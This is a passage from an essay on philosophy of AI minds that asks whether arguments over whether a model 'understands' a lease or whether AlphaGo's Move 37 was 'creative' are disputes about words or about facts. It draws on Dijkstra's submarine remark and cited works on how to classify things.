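We could ask each lawyer to predict, without using "understands" or its synonyms, how often the model will notice that two clauses in an unfamiliar lease contradict each other. If one lawyer says nine times in ten and the other says three, they disagree about a fact, and testing the model on fifty such leases would largely settle it. If they give the same answer to this and every similar question, they don't disagree about what the model will do.

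In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played Move 37, which commentators agreed no human would have made and many people called creative. Supporters of this description can point out that the program searches through possible moves, somewhat as we imagine how events might unfold. Sceptics reply that it couldn't cope with even minor variations on the rules of Go. Both sides can accept both facts, and they would probably make the same predictions about AlphaGo if they couldn't use the word "creative". Their remaining dispute would then be about whether creativity has to extend beyond one game.

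A dispute can be factual rather than verbal even when the parties agree about behaviour. The lawyers might expect the same answers from the model while one thinks it works them out from general rules and the other thinks it has memorized similar leases. Researchers may be able to settle that disagreement by looking inside the model, so we should also ask whether the parties expect to find different things there.

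Even a wholly verbal dispute may have a serious cause. One lawyer may want to know whether the manager can rely on the model's summary, and the other whether the model could take over advising her. They need different standards, and each may be using "understands" to mean meeting their own. *Don't Ask* (Boyle, 2020) suggests that disagreements which look verbal can reflect a deeper disagreement about why we are classifying things, and that researchers can't sensibly classify things just for the sake of classifying. The lawyers could stop arguing about the word and say what each wants to use the model for.

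The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that asking whether a computer can think was no more interesting than asking whether a submarine can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and we can't learn from this how either one moves. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* largely accepts the point for science, but adds that ordinary mental words matter to people in ways that technical descriptions don't. A manager told that a model understands her lease may decide not to read it herself, but she might read it if told only that the model got 47 out of 50 questions right.
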